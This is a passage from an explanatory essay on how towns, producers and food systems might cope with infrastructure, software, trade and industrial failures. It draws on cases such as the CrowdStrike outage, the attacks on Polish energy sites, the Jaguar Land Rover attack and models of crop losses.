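After a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, there would be no diesel deliveries and no neighbour with power to spare. Even the sturdier backup generators would wear out after about 3,000 hours, or four months of continuous use. Williams, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Wood Gasification in Catastrophes*, looked at whether ordinary cars could replace these generators. Wood heated with too little air to burn fully gives off a gas that can run a petrol engine, and some Swedish drivers ran their cars on it during the Second World War.

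The researchers raised the back of a 2004 Ford Falcon, removed its rear wheels and used one wheel hub to drive first a woodchipper and then a generator. The car sustained 20 kilowatts. Running 120 hours a week, it could supply 34 clinics like the one above. The chips held 3.7 times as much usable energy as the fuel used to chip them, not counting the energy needed to fell, haul and dry the wood. The researchers ran the car on petrol throughout and did not turn the chips into gas, so they tested only the mechanical half of the idea.

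The fuel and labour needs are heavy. The study assumes that a kilogram of chips yields at least 5 megajoules of gas. If the engine and generator turn a fifth of that into electricity, one car needs 72 kilograms of chips an hour, or almost nine tonnes a week. Someone also has to adjust the throttle when demand changes. In the test, the driver overcorrected and the frequency swung by about 3 cycles a second, which could damage sensitive equipment. A fixed throttle would work for a steady load such as a pump.

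Williams and colleagues calculate that powering the world's water and sewage treatment with cars running on gasified wood would take 9.6 million cars to generate electricity and 3.5 million to chip wood. With one attendant per car and 40-hour weeks, this would require about 40 million workers, not counting those who cut down the trees. There are enough old cars, but slightly too few woodchippers. Engine oil would last two or three years if people drained it from other vehicles. Hardly any gasifiers exist today, and building enough would take about seven months. The plan also depends on moving parts and workers to where they are needed, which would be doubtful after such a disaster. It is more convincing as a way for a single town with a good mechanic and a forest to keep its water pumps running.

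### The case for staying connected

Large grids are cheaper partly because their users share spare equipment. Suppose ten towns each need one generator, and any generator is out of order 10% of the time, independently of the others. An isolated town needs a second generator to have power 99% of the time (1 − 0.1²), so ten isolated towns need twenty. Even then, at least one town is without power about 10% of the time (1 − 0.99^10). If lines join the towns, fourteen generators are enough to supply all ten 99% of the time. The connected towns buy six fewer generators and have shortages about a tenth as often.

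That holds only while the lines work and the generators don't share a fault. Connections can also spread failures. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that no generator in Portugal had disconnected until six seconds before the Iberian grid's final collapse. Portugal lost power because of its link to Spain, which helped restore it a few hours later. A microgrid can keep a main-grid failure from reaching a town, as long as its switch, controls and operator perform better than Sendai's did on the first night.

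A microgrid powers only the equipment connected to it, so services that rely on equipment elsewhere can still fail. Eight companies kept their data centres in Spain and Portugal running through the blackout, but traffic at four major internet exchanges still fell by 33–70%, according to *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures affect the internet. Similarly, a clinic could have electricity but no phone signal.

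Local power also depends on imports. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and few towns could repair an inverter without foreign parts. This dependence is less urgent than a need for fuel, because a diesel generator stops within days of the last delivery, while panels may work for 25 years and batteries and inverters for ten or so. A town that already has solar equipment could get through years of broken trade with gradually declining power, but a town that orders only after the failure would be competing with everyone else for the same shipments.

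## Would local producers survive a failure of shared software?

A town with its own solar panels, bakery and machine shop still runs most of its equipment on software that thousands of other towns use. Jehn and colleagues, who reviewed 152 documents on how places withstand global catastrophes, found decentralization among the most common sources of resilience, because it can keep one failure from stopping everything. But they counted a factor after a single mention, whether the support for it was data, a model or only theory. Their result is therefore better evidence that many researchers believe in decentralization than that it works well. Decentralization protects against a software failure only to the extent that the sites run different software.

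### What a small workshop has in common with its rivals

A hypothetical workshop has four employees and makes spare parts for farm machines. Its office computer runs Windows, and its cutting machine has a controller from one of a few big manufacturers. Its drawings are in an online account, and its design program checks its licence over the internet, which some programs do every couple of weeks. Customers pay by card, and the owner uses a chatbot to help with quotes and machine settings. The workshop has its own building, tools and owner, but a fault at any of half a dozen distant companies could stop work there and at its competitors on the same morning.

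| Shared item | What a failure stops | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Office work, and sometimes the machine's display | A spare computer with a different system |
| Machine controller | The machine | An older machine with hand controls |
| Cloud account | Access to drawings and orders | Copies on a local disk or on paper |
| Software licence | Design work, after a grace period | A licence that needs no online check |
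| Card payments | Most sales | Cash or written credit |
| Design file | Every part made from it, if the file has a mistake | Parts from a different design |
| AI model | Quotes, scheduling and advice | Staff who remember how, or a model on the workshop's own computer |

Farms have similar weaknesses. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of John Deere machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, then found that somebody had locked it remotely. Anyone who can lock a stolen tractor remotely could also lock the wrong one by mistake. In May 2024 a solar storm disrupted the satellite signals that many tractors use to steer, and some American farmers had to stop planting at the height of the season, although nothing was wrong with their tractors.

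### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals.

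American hospitals have their own buildings, staff and generators, so they are a good test of whether separate sites fail independently. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) checked remotely whether hospitals' internet services were responding. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. About a fifth of the affected services had a direct role in patient care, such as access to health records, scans and fetal monitoring. More than half were irrelevant to patients or could not be identified, so the study is better evidence of how widely the fault spread than of how much harm it did.

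Recovery was slow for some hospitals because technicians had to repair each computer in person. If each repair took 15 minutes, fixing 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours, or a week's work for 53,000 people. Most of the hospital outages that Tully and colleagues timed ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than two days. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online after ten days.

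Most small businesses were probably not hit directly, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations. Computers running Linux or macOS also escaped, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Variety therefore helped, and so did small size, but only because of which product had the fault. A similar mistake in Windows itself, or in a popular card reader, would also affect small firms, many of which have nobody on staff who could carry out the repair.

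### Thirty energy sites in Poland

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment across Poland's energy system. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national team that responds to such attacks, lists as targets at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) adds that the attackers also hit a smaller heat plant, which serves 50,000 people.

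Grid operators lost contact with the wind and solar farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska believes that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too. Even if all 30 sites had stopped, the grid would have remained stable. This counts in favour of small sites, because each one mattered little to the grid and none needed its remote link to generate power.

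But the sites used the same few types of equipment, often with the password that the manufacturer or installer had set, and the attackers damaged devices at all of them on one day. At some sites, the computer that displays the substation's status had a different password. The attackers failed to get into those computers, which survived. Setting different passwords is a free way to add variety, which is usually expensive.

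The two heat plants did better than the wind and solar farms. At the large one, security software blocked the destructive program, although intruders had been in the plant's network months earlier. The smaller one briefly lost its steam turbine and water treatment system, but its operators reacted quickly and nobody's heating went off. Substations at wind and solar farms usually have no staff on site to react that quickly. A region that replaces one big power station with hundreds of unstaffed small ones loses some of this protection unless it also pays for people who can reach them.

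### Turning the power back on by hand

In December 2015, Ukrainian grid workers showed that staff can restore power manually after a cyberattack. The attack cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. SANS, a security training organisation, describes how field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. At one company, 30 substations were offline, and all 80,000 affected customers had power again within about three and a half hours, while the other companies' customers had it back within six.

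The companies did this while their control software was still infected, and they were still working under constraints when CISA's investigators reported on the attack. Losing the software did not itself cause the blackout, because a local grid without its control software normally keeps supplying power until something opens a breaker, as SANS points out. The Polish wind farms kept turning in much the same way. SANS also warns that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large areas by hand. Manual restoration requires breakers that a person can operate and enough people who know which ones to close. A small bakery with a simple oven can easily be run by hand, but a highly automated greenhouse may lack both manual controls and enough people who know how to use them.

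### Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers

A producer can also go out of business when its own computers are working. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production at its British factories for five weeks from September 1, 2025, after an attack on its computer systems. Output did not return to normal until mid-November, according to *Beyond the breach*, an analysis by the law firm Howard Kennedy.

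The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the cyber attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). The Independent adds that Jaguar Land Rover bore over half of the cost. That leaves less than £950 million for the others, or under £190,000 each on average.

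Even a modest loss can close a firm that has little cash. Claims Journal (2025) reports that some small suppliers told a parliamentary committee they would run out of cash within a week. It also covers a survey of 84 firms around Birmingham and Coventry, most of them in JLR's supply chain. Of the firms surveyed, 45% reported significant financial effects and 14% were making staff redundant. Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* adds that 17% were asking banks for more finance. Firms in trouble were probably more likely to answer. The respondents had about 350 employees on average, so they were not mostly tiny workshops.

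There were a great many suppliers, many of them close to the factories, and their machines worked, but they still lost orders because they depended on the same customer, as the Ukrainian firms with buyers in the Donbas had. More customers would have helped, as would enough cash for two or three months, but better computer security at the suppliers would not have saved any orders. The British government offered a £1.5 billion guarantee to support the supply chain. London Business School's *The new cybersecurity imperative* acknowledges that such support may be unavoidable in the short term but argues against making it the normal remedy.

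### The argument over software monoculture

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is dangerous for everyone to run the same software. The best-known case that it is dangerous is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), published by an industry association that had campaigned against Microsoft. At the time, Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* makes the same point as the example of the ten plants, that spare copies protect against random faults but only different kinds of system protect against a shared flaw. Geer and colleagues expected the danger to grow fastest among ordinary users with little technical skill, a group that includes most small producers.

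Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later changed his mind about much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, networks and protection, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He argued that running two systems takes more money and expertise, and that one system secured by experts is safer than two run by people who know less. He also argued that two kinds of system are little better than one, and that mixing them lets attackers in through the weaker one.

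The strength of these objections depends on whether one system can work without the other. Suppose two systems each have an independent 3% chance of a disabling flaw in a year, as in the ten-plant example. A company that needs both has a 5.9% chance that at least one stops, compared with 3% if it needed only one. If ten bakeries all use the same system, the chance that they all stop together is 3%, but splitting them evenly between the two systems lowers it to 0.09%. Even if poorer upkeep doubled each system's risk to 6%, that chance would be only 0.36%. Schneier's reply is therefore stronger for one company's network than for separate producers of the same good.

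This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the two systems' flaws are independent. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, variety in computing may not go deep enough, because developers learn from one another and programmers tend to overlook the same situations. Competing products can also share components. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does, turned up in competing products from many companies. If a third of the serious flaws in the bakery example affected both systems, the chance of losing all ten bakeries would rise back to about 1%. AI could make this worse if rival companies use the same few models to write their code and the models make the same mistakes.

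Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, prefer a compromise: everyone runs the same system, but a program automatically varies each copy. One form of this, now common, changes where each computer stores things in memory, so an attack that works on one may fail on the next. A small firm gets the benefit without learning a second system. This variation would not have helped against the CrowdStrike update, though, because varied copies of a program still follow the same faulty instructions.

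### When AI finds the flaws

The attackers in Poland got a long way with unchanged passwords. AI also gives attackers a growing supply of newly discovered flaws, which puts most pressure on whoever is slowest to install the fixes. Suppose that serious flaws come to light at random, every d days on average, and that attackers can use each one immediately. A bank installs every fix within a day. The workshop's owner installs updates every 30 days. The share of the time that each is exposed to at least one known flaw is

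bank = 1 − e^(−1/d)

workshop = 1 − (1 − e^(−30/d)) / (30/d)

If a new flaw appears every 50 days, the bank is exposed 2% of the time and the workshop 25%. If AI finds one every 10 days, those figures rise to 10% and 68%.

Automatic updates would let the workshop install fixes nearly as quickly as the bank, at no cost. They would also deliver the next faulty update to every workshop at once, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. A sensible arrangement is to update a few computers first and the rest a day later. In the example with a flaw every 10 days, the extra day raises the later group's exposure from 10% to 18%, which seems acceptable in return for some warning of a faulty update. Ten independent bakeries could agree to do this, but somebody would have to organise it.

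AI also weakens a protection that unusual software used to have. Few attackers would spend weeks studying a controller that only twenty workshops use, but an AI system might do it for a few dollars. But AI can help a small software company find and fix flaws in its products, which makes it cheaper to maintain a variety of software. For now, the weaker protection probably matters more to small producers, because an attacker needs only one working flaw while the producer has to get every fix tested and installed. A workshop is likely to be safer with common, well-maintained software and a way to work without it than with obscure software that nobody maintains.

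### AI as a tool for small producers

AI could also make small producers more competitive, which would lower the daily cost of having them. For example, it could do work that costs the same however much a firm produces, such as bookkeeping, ordering and planning maintenance. The bakery has fixed costs of $600 a day and spends another $1 on each loaf. Suppose AI cuts the fixed costs to $400, or makes possible a robotic production line that costs $1,200 a day but lowers the cost of each extra loaf to 70 cents.

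| Bakery | Minimum efficient scale | Cost per loaf at 300 a day | Cost per loaf at 6,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 6,000 loaves a day | $3.00 | $1.10 |
| AI does office work | 4,000 | $2.33 | $1.07 |
| AI runs a robotic line | about 17,100 | $4.70 | $0.90 |

The office software helps the village bakery far more than the big one, while the robots favour the big bakery and nearly triple the minimum efficient scale. Whether AI favours small producers therefore depends on what it automates. A cheap robot that one bakery could use for ten jobs would shift the advantage back towards small producers.

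The most obvious use of AI in an emergency is design. An AI system could speed up work on thousands of other parts that need redrawing, as the Chiari valve did. It would have been little help to most of the pandemic volunteers, who had designs but lacked materials and testers. The gain may be larger for repairs like those in Syria, where local technicians depended on engineers abroad to check their drawings online. If the connection failed, an AI model on a local computer would be a poor substitute for those engineers, but much better than having no one to check the drawings.

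Such a model has to be open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produced. Anyone can download the model and then run it without an account or a connection. It needs roughly as much memory as the number of parameters times the size of each one. A model with 30 billion parameters at four bits (half a byte) each needs about 15 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold. One with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes, far more than a normal workshop would have. If the desktop draws 400 watts, two hours of use a day takes 0.8 kWh, less than a tenth of what the village clinic's solar system supplies.

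Nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded model or break it with an update, but everyone who uses it is still exposed to the same mistakes. If a thousand workshops ask the same model how to rewire the same pump and the answer is wrong, they may all burn out their motors. Smaller models generally make more mistakes than the large ones in data centres, and during a failure it is harder to look up the right answer. Workshops would have to test the model's advice on one pump before relying on it for the rest.

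TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. No town or region could make its own, and few countries could. Existing computers may run for years, so losing access to new ones would do harm slowly, as it would with imported solar panels. The problem becomes urgent if producers can no longer work without AI and need a steady supply of new machines. Pendleton and colleagues see a precedent in the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the resulting attacks ever since. A workshop that hands its scheduling and machine settings to an online AI service could repeat that mistake on a small scale.

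### Thirty days without the internet

A producer can test whether it is independent by disconnecting from outside networks. Governments already ask operators of essential services to prepare for this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate their vital systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly. SecurityWeek describes a similar American programme that aims for weeks or months of isolation and also tells operators to practise manual operation.

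Three months would be a lot to ask of a bakery, but 30 days is long enough to be informative. A weekend offline mostly tests patience. A month brings at least one licence check for many programs, a payday, several deliveries and probably a breakdown. A reasonable set of conditions for calling a group of local producers independent would be that:

- each site makes at least half of its normal output for 30 days with no internet or mobile data
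- customers can pay, and the site can pay its staff and suppliers, without cards or online banking
- somebody who works there can restore a wiped computer from a local copy, using printed instructions
- staff run the essential machines by hand, or on a spare controller, for at least one full shift
- no single software company, online account or repair contractor could stop more than a third of the group's combined output

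The producers and their main local suppliers should all take the test at the same time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) recommends isolating all vital systems together, because testing one or a few may leave some dependencies hidden. A factory may find, for instance, that its machines get their clock time or staff logins from a disconnected office server. Operators will also compete for the same technicians, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. Separate tests could miss this, since one electrician could help ten bakeries pass in turn but could not help them all at once.

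The guidance also contains a warning for decentralized production. The directorate accepts that an organisation with widely spread sites may not be able to isolate each one completely, because the sites often need outside communication lines to work together. Thirty wind farms under one remote operator are harder to isolate than one large power station with its own control room. Separately run bakeries are easier to isolate, as long as each can decide for itself what to bake.

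Passing the test would not rule out a fault already in the machines, such as a date that every controller of one make will mishandle next January. Being offline does not protect against such a fault and may prevent the machines from getting the fix. The group would need a different make of controller at some sites, or machines that people can run without a controller.

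## Could regions feed themselves if trade or industry stopped?

A bakery that can work for 30 days without the internet still needs flour, and its supply could fail for two reasons. If imports stop, a region has to live on what its farms grow. If industry stops, those farms lose their fertilizer, fuel, pesticides and electricity, and grow less. Singapore buys more than 90% of its food abroad, so a loss of imports would hurt it within weeks, but it grows so little that losing farm supplies would barely change how much food it has. Iowa could do without imported food for years, but its corn depends on diesel and on nitrogen fertilizer, which factories make from air and natural gas.

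An AI-driven failure could stop either trade or industry. Faulty software at ports and banks would hold up imports while farms carried on as usual. A long, continent-wide blackout would also stop the fertilizer plants.

### How far away the food is

Kinnunen, Guillaume and colleagues (2020), in *Local food crop production can fulfil demand for less than one-third*, used a computer model to match what the world's people eat with what farms grow so that food travelled as little as possible. The model covered six types of crop, including wheat and similar cereals, rice, maize and cassava. Even then, only 11–28% of people, depending on the crop, could get their usual amount from within 100 kilometres. For 26–64%, the nearest available supply was more than 1,000 kilometres away.

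Wheat, barley and rye travel farthest because they grow poorly in the tropics. Half of the world's people could get enough of these cereals from within 900 kilometres, but a quarter would need supplies from more than 5,200 kilometres away. Maize grows in more places, and three-quarters of people could get enough of it from within 1,000 kilometres.

These distances assume people's current diets. In an emergency, people in a city with no wheat nearby could eat cassava. Even when Kinnunen and colleagues let any of the six crops replace any other, one huge area of interdependent regions remained, with several smaller ones around it. But the model counts only crops grown for people to eat. A region with many pigs and chickens also grows or stores a lot of animal feed, much of which people could eat if they had to.

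Whole countries also do poorly when measured against a healthy diet. *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance* (Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared what 186 countries produced in 2020 with the recommended amounts of seven food groups. Only Guyana produced enough of all seven. China and Vietnam produced enough of six, more than a third of countries produced enough of two or fewer, and six countries, including Qatar and Yemen, produced enough of none. Countries most often fell short on vegetables and fish. Trade within existing economic unions would raise the number of food groups a country has enough of by about 0.25 on average, and trade within whole world regions would raise it by 1.4.

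This standard is stricter than survival requires, since people can live a long time without fish. Stehl and colleagues note that a country may grow little of a food because imports are cheaper. But new orchards and dairy herds take years to establish, so current production is a fair guide to what a country would have in the first season without imports. Starchy staples such as grain and potatoes matter most in that season, and 55% of countries do not grow enough of them.

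### A city of 91,800 people

A small city with good farmland around it has much better prospects. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, studied Palmerston North in New Zealand, whose population is close to that of the world's median city. They measured lawns and gardens on aerial images of 96 randomly chosen house plots, did the same for parks, school grounds and sports fields, and scaled up the results to estimate that about a fifth of the built-up area could be planted. They found that peas in the city and potatoes in the fields outside it would supply a person's energy and protein from the least land.

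| Land | Area | Crop | People fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the plantable land in the city | 548 hectares | Peas | 18,751 |
| Fields at the city's edge | 1,140 hectares | Potatoes | 73,049 |
| More fields at the city's edge | 110 hectares | Canola, for tractor fuel | None directly |

The gardens contribute little food. Feeding one person for a year takes 292 square metres of peas, and the average house plot has 150 square metres of plantable land. A household that planted three-quarters of that would grow about two-fifths of one person's food. The potato fields need only 156 square metres per person and far less labour. Together, the fields for food and fuel cover an area only slightly more than a third the size of the city.

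However, this plan covers only the loss of trade and imported fuel. Boyd and Wilson assume that the city still has electricity and piped water, and that yields stay at today's levels, which depend on fertilizer, pesticides and purchased seed. They also did not check which fields near the city are suitable. Most people would have a grim diet of nearly three kilograms of potatoes a day. A dense city of apartment blocks would have fewer gardens and need farmland much further out, so it would take more fuel to bring the food in.

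### Farms without power or the internet

Losing electricity or internet access can disrupt a modern farm long before its fertilizer runs out. *Resilience in Agriculture* (Kuntke, Linsner and colleagues, 2022) reports group interviews with 52 German farmers, followed by a survey of 118 people, nearly all of them farmers. In the survey, 58% said they could keep operating for less than 24 hours without electricity, and only 14% said a week or more. Without the internet, 36% expected to last less than a day.

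Livestock farms depend most on electricity. In past blackouts, some farms without a working generator lost all their animals within hours because the ventilation stopped and the animals could not be moved outside in the weather. 42% of respondents had no generator, but livestock farms had taken more precautions than other farms. A generator does not solve every problem. One dairy farmer said it took two days to get the milking robots running properly again after a short power cut.

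Crop farms can manage without electricity for longer, but they rely more on communications. About a third of the people who used farm-management software expected it to stop working offline, and two-thirds kept its data in the cloud. None of the farmers interviewed mentioned this dependence as a risk until the researchers brought it up.

The figures are guesses by farmers who volunteered through one association's mailing list. Kuntke and colleagues think that most of these farms could still do their essential work without a network connection. The season would also matter. A wheat grower who loses the internet for a week in January may barely notice, but one who loses it for a week at harvest could lose part of the crop if the contractor who owns the combine harvester can't be reached or can't run it. Neighbours could solve some of this with a notebook and a USB stick, and several farmers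 said they would do this.

### When the fertilizer and fuel run out

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) provides the main estimate of what happens over the following years. It models a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, which could result from a worldwide cyberattack on electrical grids, for example. It covers wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat.

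They began with maps that divide the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across. For each cell, they had the yield around 2010 and estimates of how much nitrogen and pesticide farmers applied, how much of the land had irrigation, and whether farmers used machines. They added climate and soil, because a field in a desert yields little however much fertilizer it gets. Then, for each crop, they fitted an equation of the form

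ln(expected yield) = b0 + b1 × nitrogen + b2 × pesticides + b3 × irrigation + b4 × machinery + climate and soil terms

Because the left side is a logarithm, each input multiplies the yield instead of adding a fixed amount. For example, losing machinery cuts soybean yields by 36%, whether the field would otherwise produce one tonne or three. The researchers fitted the equation to 80% of the cells, tested it on the rest, and then ran it with the inputs farmers would have after the catastrophe.

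In the first year, farmers can still run their machines because the world's diesel stocks exceed farming's annual fuel use. Fertilizer and pesticides fall to roughly a tenth of normal. Electric irrigation pumps stop, and people slaughter most livestock for food. From the second year there is no fuel, fertilizer or pesticide, and oxen pull the ploughs and supply the only manure.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
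|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Losses vary widely by region. North America loses almost half its yields once stocks run out, and parts of central Europe could lose 75%. Africa, where many farmers use little fertilizer and few machines, loses about 26%, and its losses change little after the first year.

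The real losses would probably be worse. The model has no data on seeds or crop varieties, but most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, and the seed companies might not be operating. The model also compares places that have tractors with places where people have farmed with oxen for generations. A Kansas farmer who lost the tractor would have no trained oxen or ox-drawn plough, and wouldn't know how to use them. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, put the loss at 60%. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025) puts it at up to 40% for staple crops, but two of its authors also worked on the Moersdorf study, so it is hardly an independent check.

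A particular worry is that crops would remove more nitrogen from the soil than manure could replace. The model assumes one ox per five hectares, and an ox produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year in its manure, or 8 kilograms per hectare. A wheat crop of 2.6 tonnes per hectare removes about 50 kilograms. Crops would therefore depend partly on nitrogen already in the soil, and yields could keep falling unless farmers planted more beans, peas or clover. The closest real tests are Cuba and North Korea, which lost most of their imported fuel and fertilizer in the 1990s.

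In their 2026 review, Jehn and colleagues say that low-input regions should be able to keep production near its current level, but that level is often low. A field whose yield drops from 8 tonnes to 4 still produces more than one that stays at 1.5. Some of the apparent stability also comes from the method. The equation tends to overestimate the poorest yields, and whenever it predicted that a cell would grow more after the catastrophe than before, the researchers recorded no change. Some poor regions may therefore lose more than the maps indicate. Whether a region can feed itself depends on how many people live on each hectare as well as on how much its farms lose.

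### A calorie budget for one town

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 800 hectares of wheat and nothing else. Boyd and Wilson use 8,686 kilojoules of food energy per person per day. A tonne of wheat contains about 14 million kilojoules, so the town needs

10,000 × 8,686 × 365 / 14,000,000 ≈ 2,265 tonnes a year

Assume that a normal harvest is 5 tonnes per hectare, that farmers keep 0.2 tonnes per hectare as seed, and that mice, damp and milling take a tenth of the rest. Then

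people fed = 10,000 × 800 × (yield − 0.2) × 0.9 / 2,265

Moersdorf and colleagues' losses for wheat give the second and third rows of the table below. The last row uses their worst regional figure.

| Situation | Yield per hectare | People fed from 800 hectares | Hectares needed to feed 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 5.0 tonnes | 15,300 | 520 |
| First year without industry | 3.15 tonnes | 9,400 | 850 |
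| Later years | 2.6 tonnes | 7,600 | 1,050 |
| Later years in a badly affected region | 1.25 tonnes | 3,300 | 2,400 |

If only imports stop, the town has enough wheat for one and a half times its population. If industry stops too, it has slightly too little in the first year and can feed only three-quarters of its people after that. Stored grain or slightly smaller rations could cover the first year's shortfall, and the town would have that year to find another 250 hectares.

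Fuel may be the easiest input to replace. By Boyd and Wilson's figures, a hectare of wheat needs 43 litres of diesel a year, and a hectare of canola yields 1,228 litres of biodiesel. Running tractors on 1,050 hectares of wheat would therefore take 37 hectares of canola, or perhaps 75 if canola yields also halved. That is a small amount of land to give up to avoid switching to oxen. The town would still need a press, a small refinery, methanol or another alcohol to make the biodiesel, and someone to maintain the tractors. Supplying nitrogen takes much more land, because a field growing clover to restore the soil produces no wheat that year.

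The budget covers only food energy. People also need fat, vitamins and enough protein, and a town that eats only wheat can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Adding potatoes, beans and a few hens would make the diet healthier and the harvest more reliable, but would take some extra land or labour.

### Buying food from somewhere else

In the later years of this example, the town will want to buy grain, but its usual suppliers will also have lost much of their harvest. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the Moersdorf yields to a model of world trade in the same four crops. In the model, most countries lost 25–50% of their imports. Major food exporters usually farm with a lot of fertilizer and machinery, so their harvests fall the most when these inputs are lost.

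Even this is optimistic, because the model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. Suppose a country grows 100 units of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. If it loses 48% of its harvest, in the model it still exports about 16 units and keeps 36 for its own people, who normally eat 70. To stay in power, its government would almost certainly ban exports, and importers would get nothing. The country could free some grain by slaughtering livestock and eating their feed, but it would probably feed its own people first. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that long-distance trade largely ends because most ships and trucks stop, which seems safer for planning.

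But most disasters are not global, and trade saves lives when one region's harvest fails and another's doesn't. The best-studied case is India under British rule, where harvests depended on the monsoon and famines killed 15 to 30 million people between 1875 and 1919. In *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, Burgess and Donaldson (2012) used the spread of the railways from 1861 to 1930 to compare how a bad monsoon affected a district before and after it had a line.

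In an isolated district, a drought that halved the harvest might double the price of grain. Farmers with grain to sell got about the same money for half the crop, but a weaver's wages bought half as much food. A railway brought in grain from districts with better rain and kept the price down. Burgess and Donaldson found that once a district had a railway, local rainfall affected food prices less and farmers' money incomes more. People's real incomes, meaning what their money could buy, became steadier, and the link between poor rains and deaths almost vanished. In their earlier paper, *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, they found that railways weakened the effect of local rain shortages on famine.

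Critics of British rule have long argued the opposite, that trains carried grain out of hungry districts to buyers who could pay more. This happened, notably in the famine of 1876–78, when India kept exporting grain. Both claims can be true, because railways let traders send food to wherever people can pay for it. That helps a district where people still have money, but can harm one where they have none. An AI-driven slump could cause the same harm, because the trains would still run but many people might have no wages.

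Europe had a similar experience without railways. In 1815 Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted, and the haze it left in the upper atmosphere spoiled the next year's summer and harvest across western Europe. Jehn and colleagues write that only imports from Russia averted famine, which is too generous because hunger and the typhus that came with it killed tens of thousands of people in Ireland, and parts of Switzerland starved. Without Russian grain, though, many more people would have died. The grain travelled by sailing ship and horse cart, so some long-distance food trade is possible without electricity or diesel. But carts were slow and expensive, and the Swiss, far from any port, were among the last to get the grain.

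### Qatar's milk and Singapore's vegetables

Two rich countries have recently tried to produce more of their own food, but only Qatar reached its goal. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three other Arab states cut ties with Qatar, and the Saudis closed its only land border, which much of its fresh milk had crossed by truck. Turkey and Iran sent replacements within days. A Qatari company, Baladna, then began flying in dairy cows. It planned to fly in 4,000, and press reports put the delivery cost at about $8 million, or $2,000 a cow, several times the cost by sea. By 2019 Qatar was producing about as much fresh milk as it consumed, up from less than a third before the embargo.

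Qatar produced its milk locally but with very little self-sufficiency. The cows live in cooled sheds in a desert, drink desalinated water and eat mostly imported feed. If Qatar had lost its sea routes as well, the milk would have run out soon after the feed did. Fresh milk is also a small part of a diet. Qatar is one of the six countries that met none of Stehl and colleagues' seven targets in 2020, not even the one for dairy, which also covers foods such as cheese.

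In 2019 Singapore set a goal of producing 30% of its nutritional needs by 2030, up from less than 10%, to prepare for a possible loss of imports. It later offered farms a S$60 million (about US$45 million) fund for new technology. In May 2025 Stehl and colleagues cited the plan as an example of how a country can grow more food, but the government dropped the goal that November. The new targets for 2035 are to produce 20% of the vegetables, bean sprouts and mushrooms that Singaporeans eat and 30% of the eggs and seafood. In 2024 local farms supplied 8% and 26% respectively.

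Several of Singapore's high-tech farms had closed by then. Land and electricity were expensive, investors had lost interest, and shoppers could buy cheaper vegetables from Malaysia. If an indoor farm uses 10 kilowatt-hours to grow a kilogram of lettuce and pays 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity alone costs $2 a kilogram. Lettuce also has so few calories that a person would have to eat about 14 kilograms a day to live on it.

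Baladna had advantages that Singapore's growers lacked. Its main competitors were shut out of the country for three and a half years, its customers had just seen empty shelves, and it made a product that people buy every week. Singapore's growers had to compete with imports. They have done best with eggs, meeting about a third of local demand, but the hens eat imported feed.

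## What did people produce for themselves when economies broke down?

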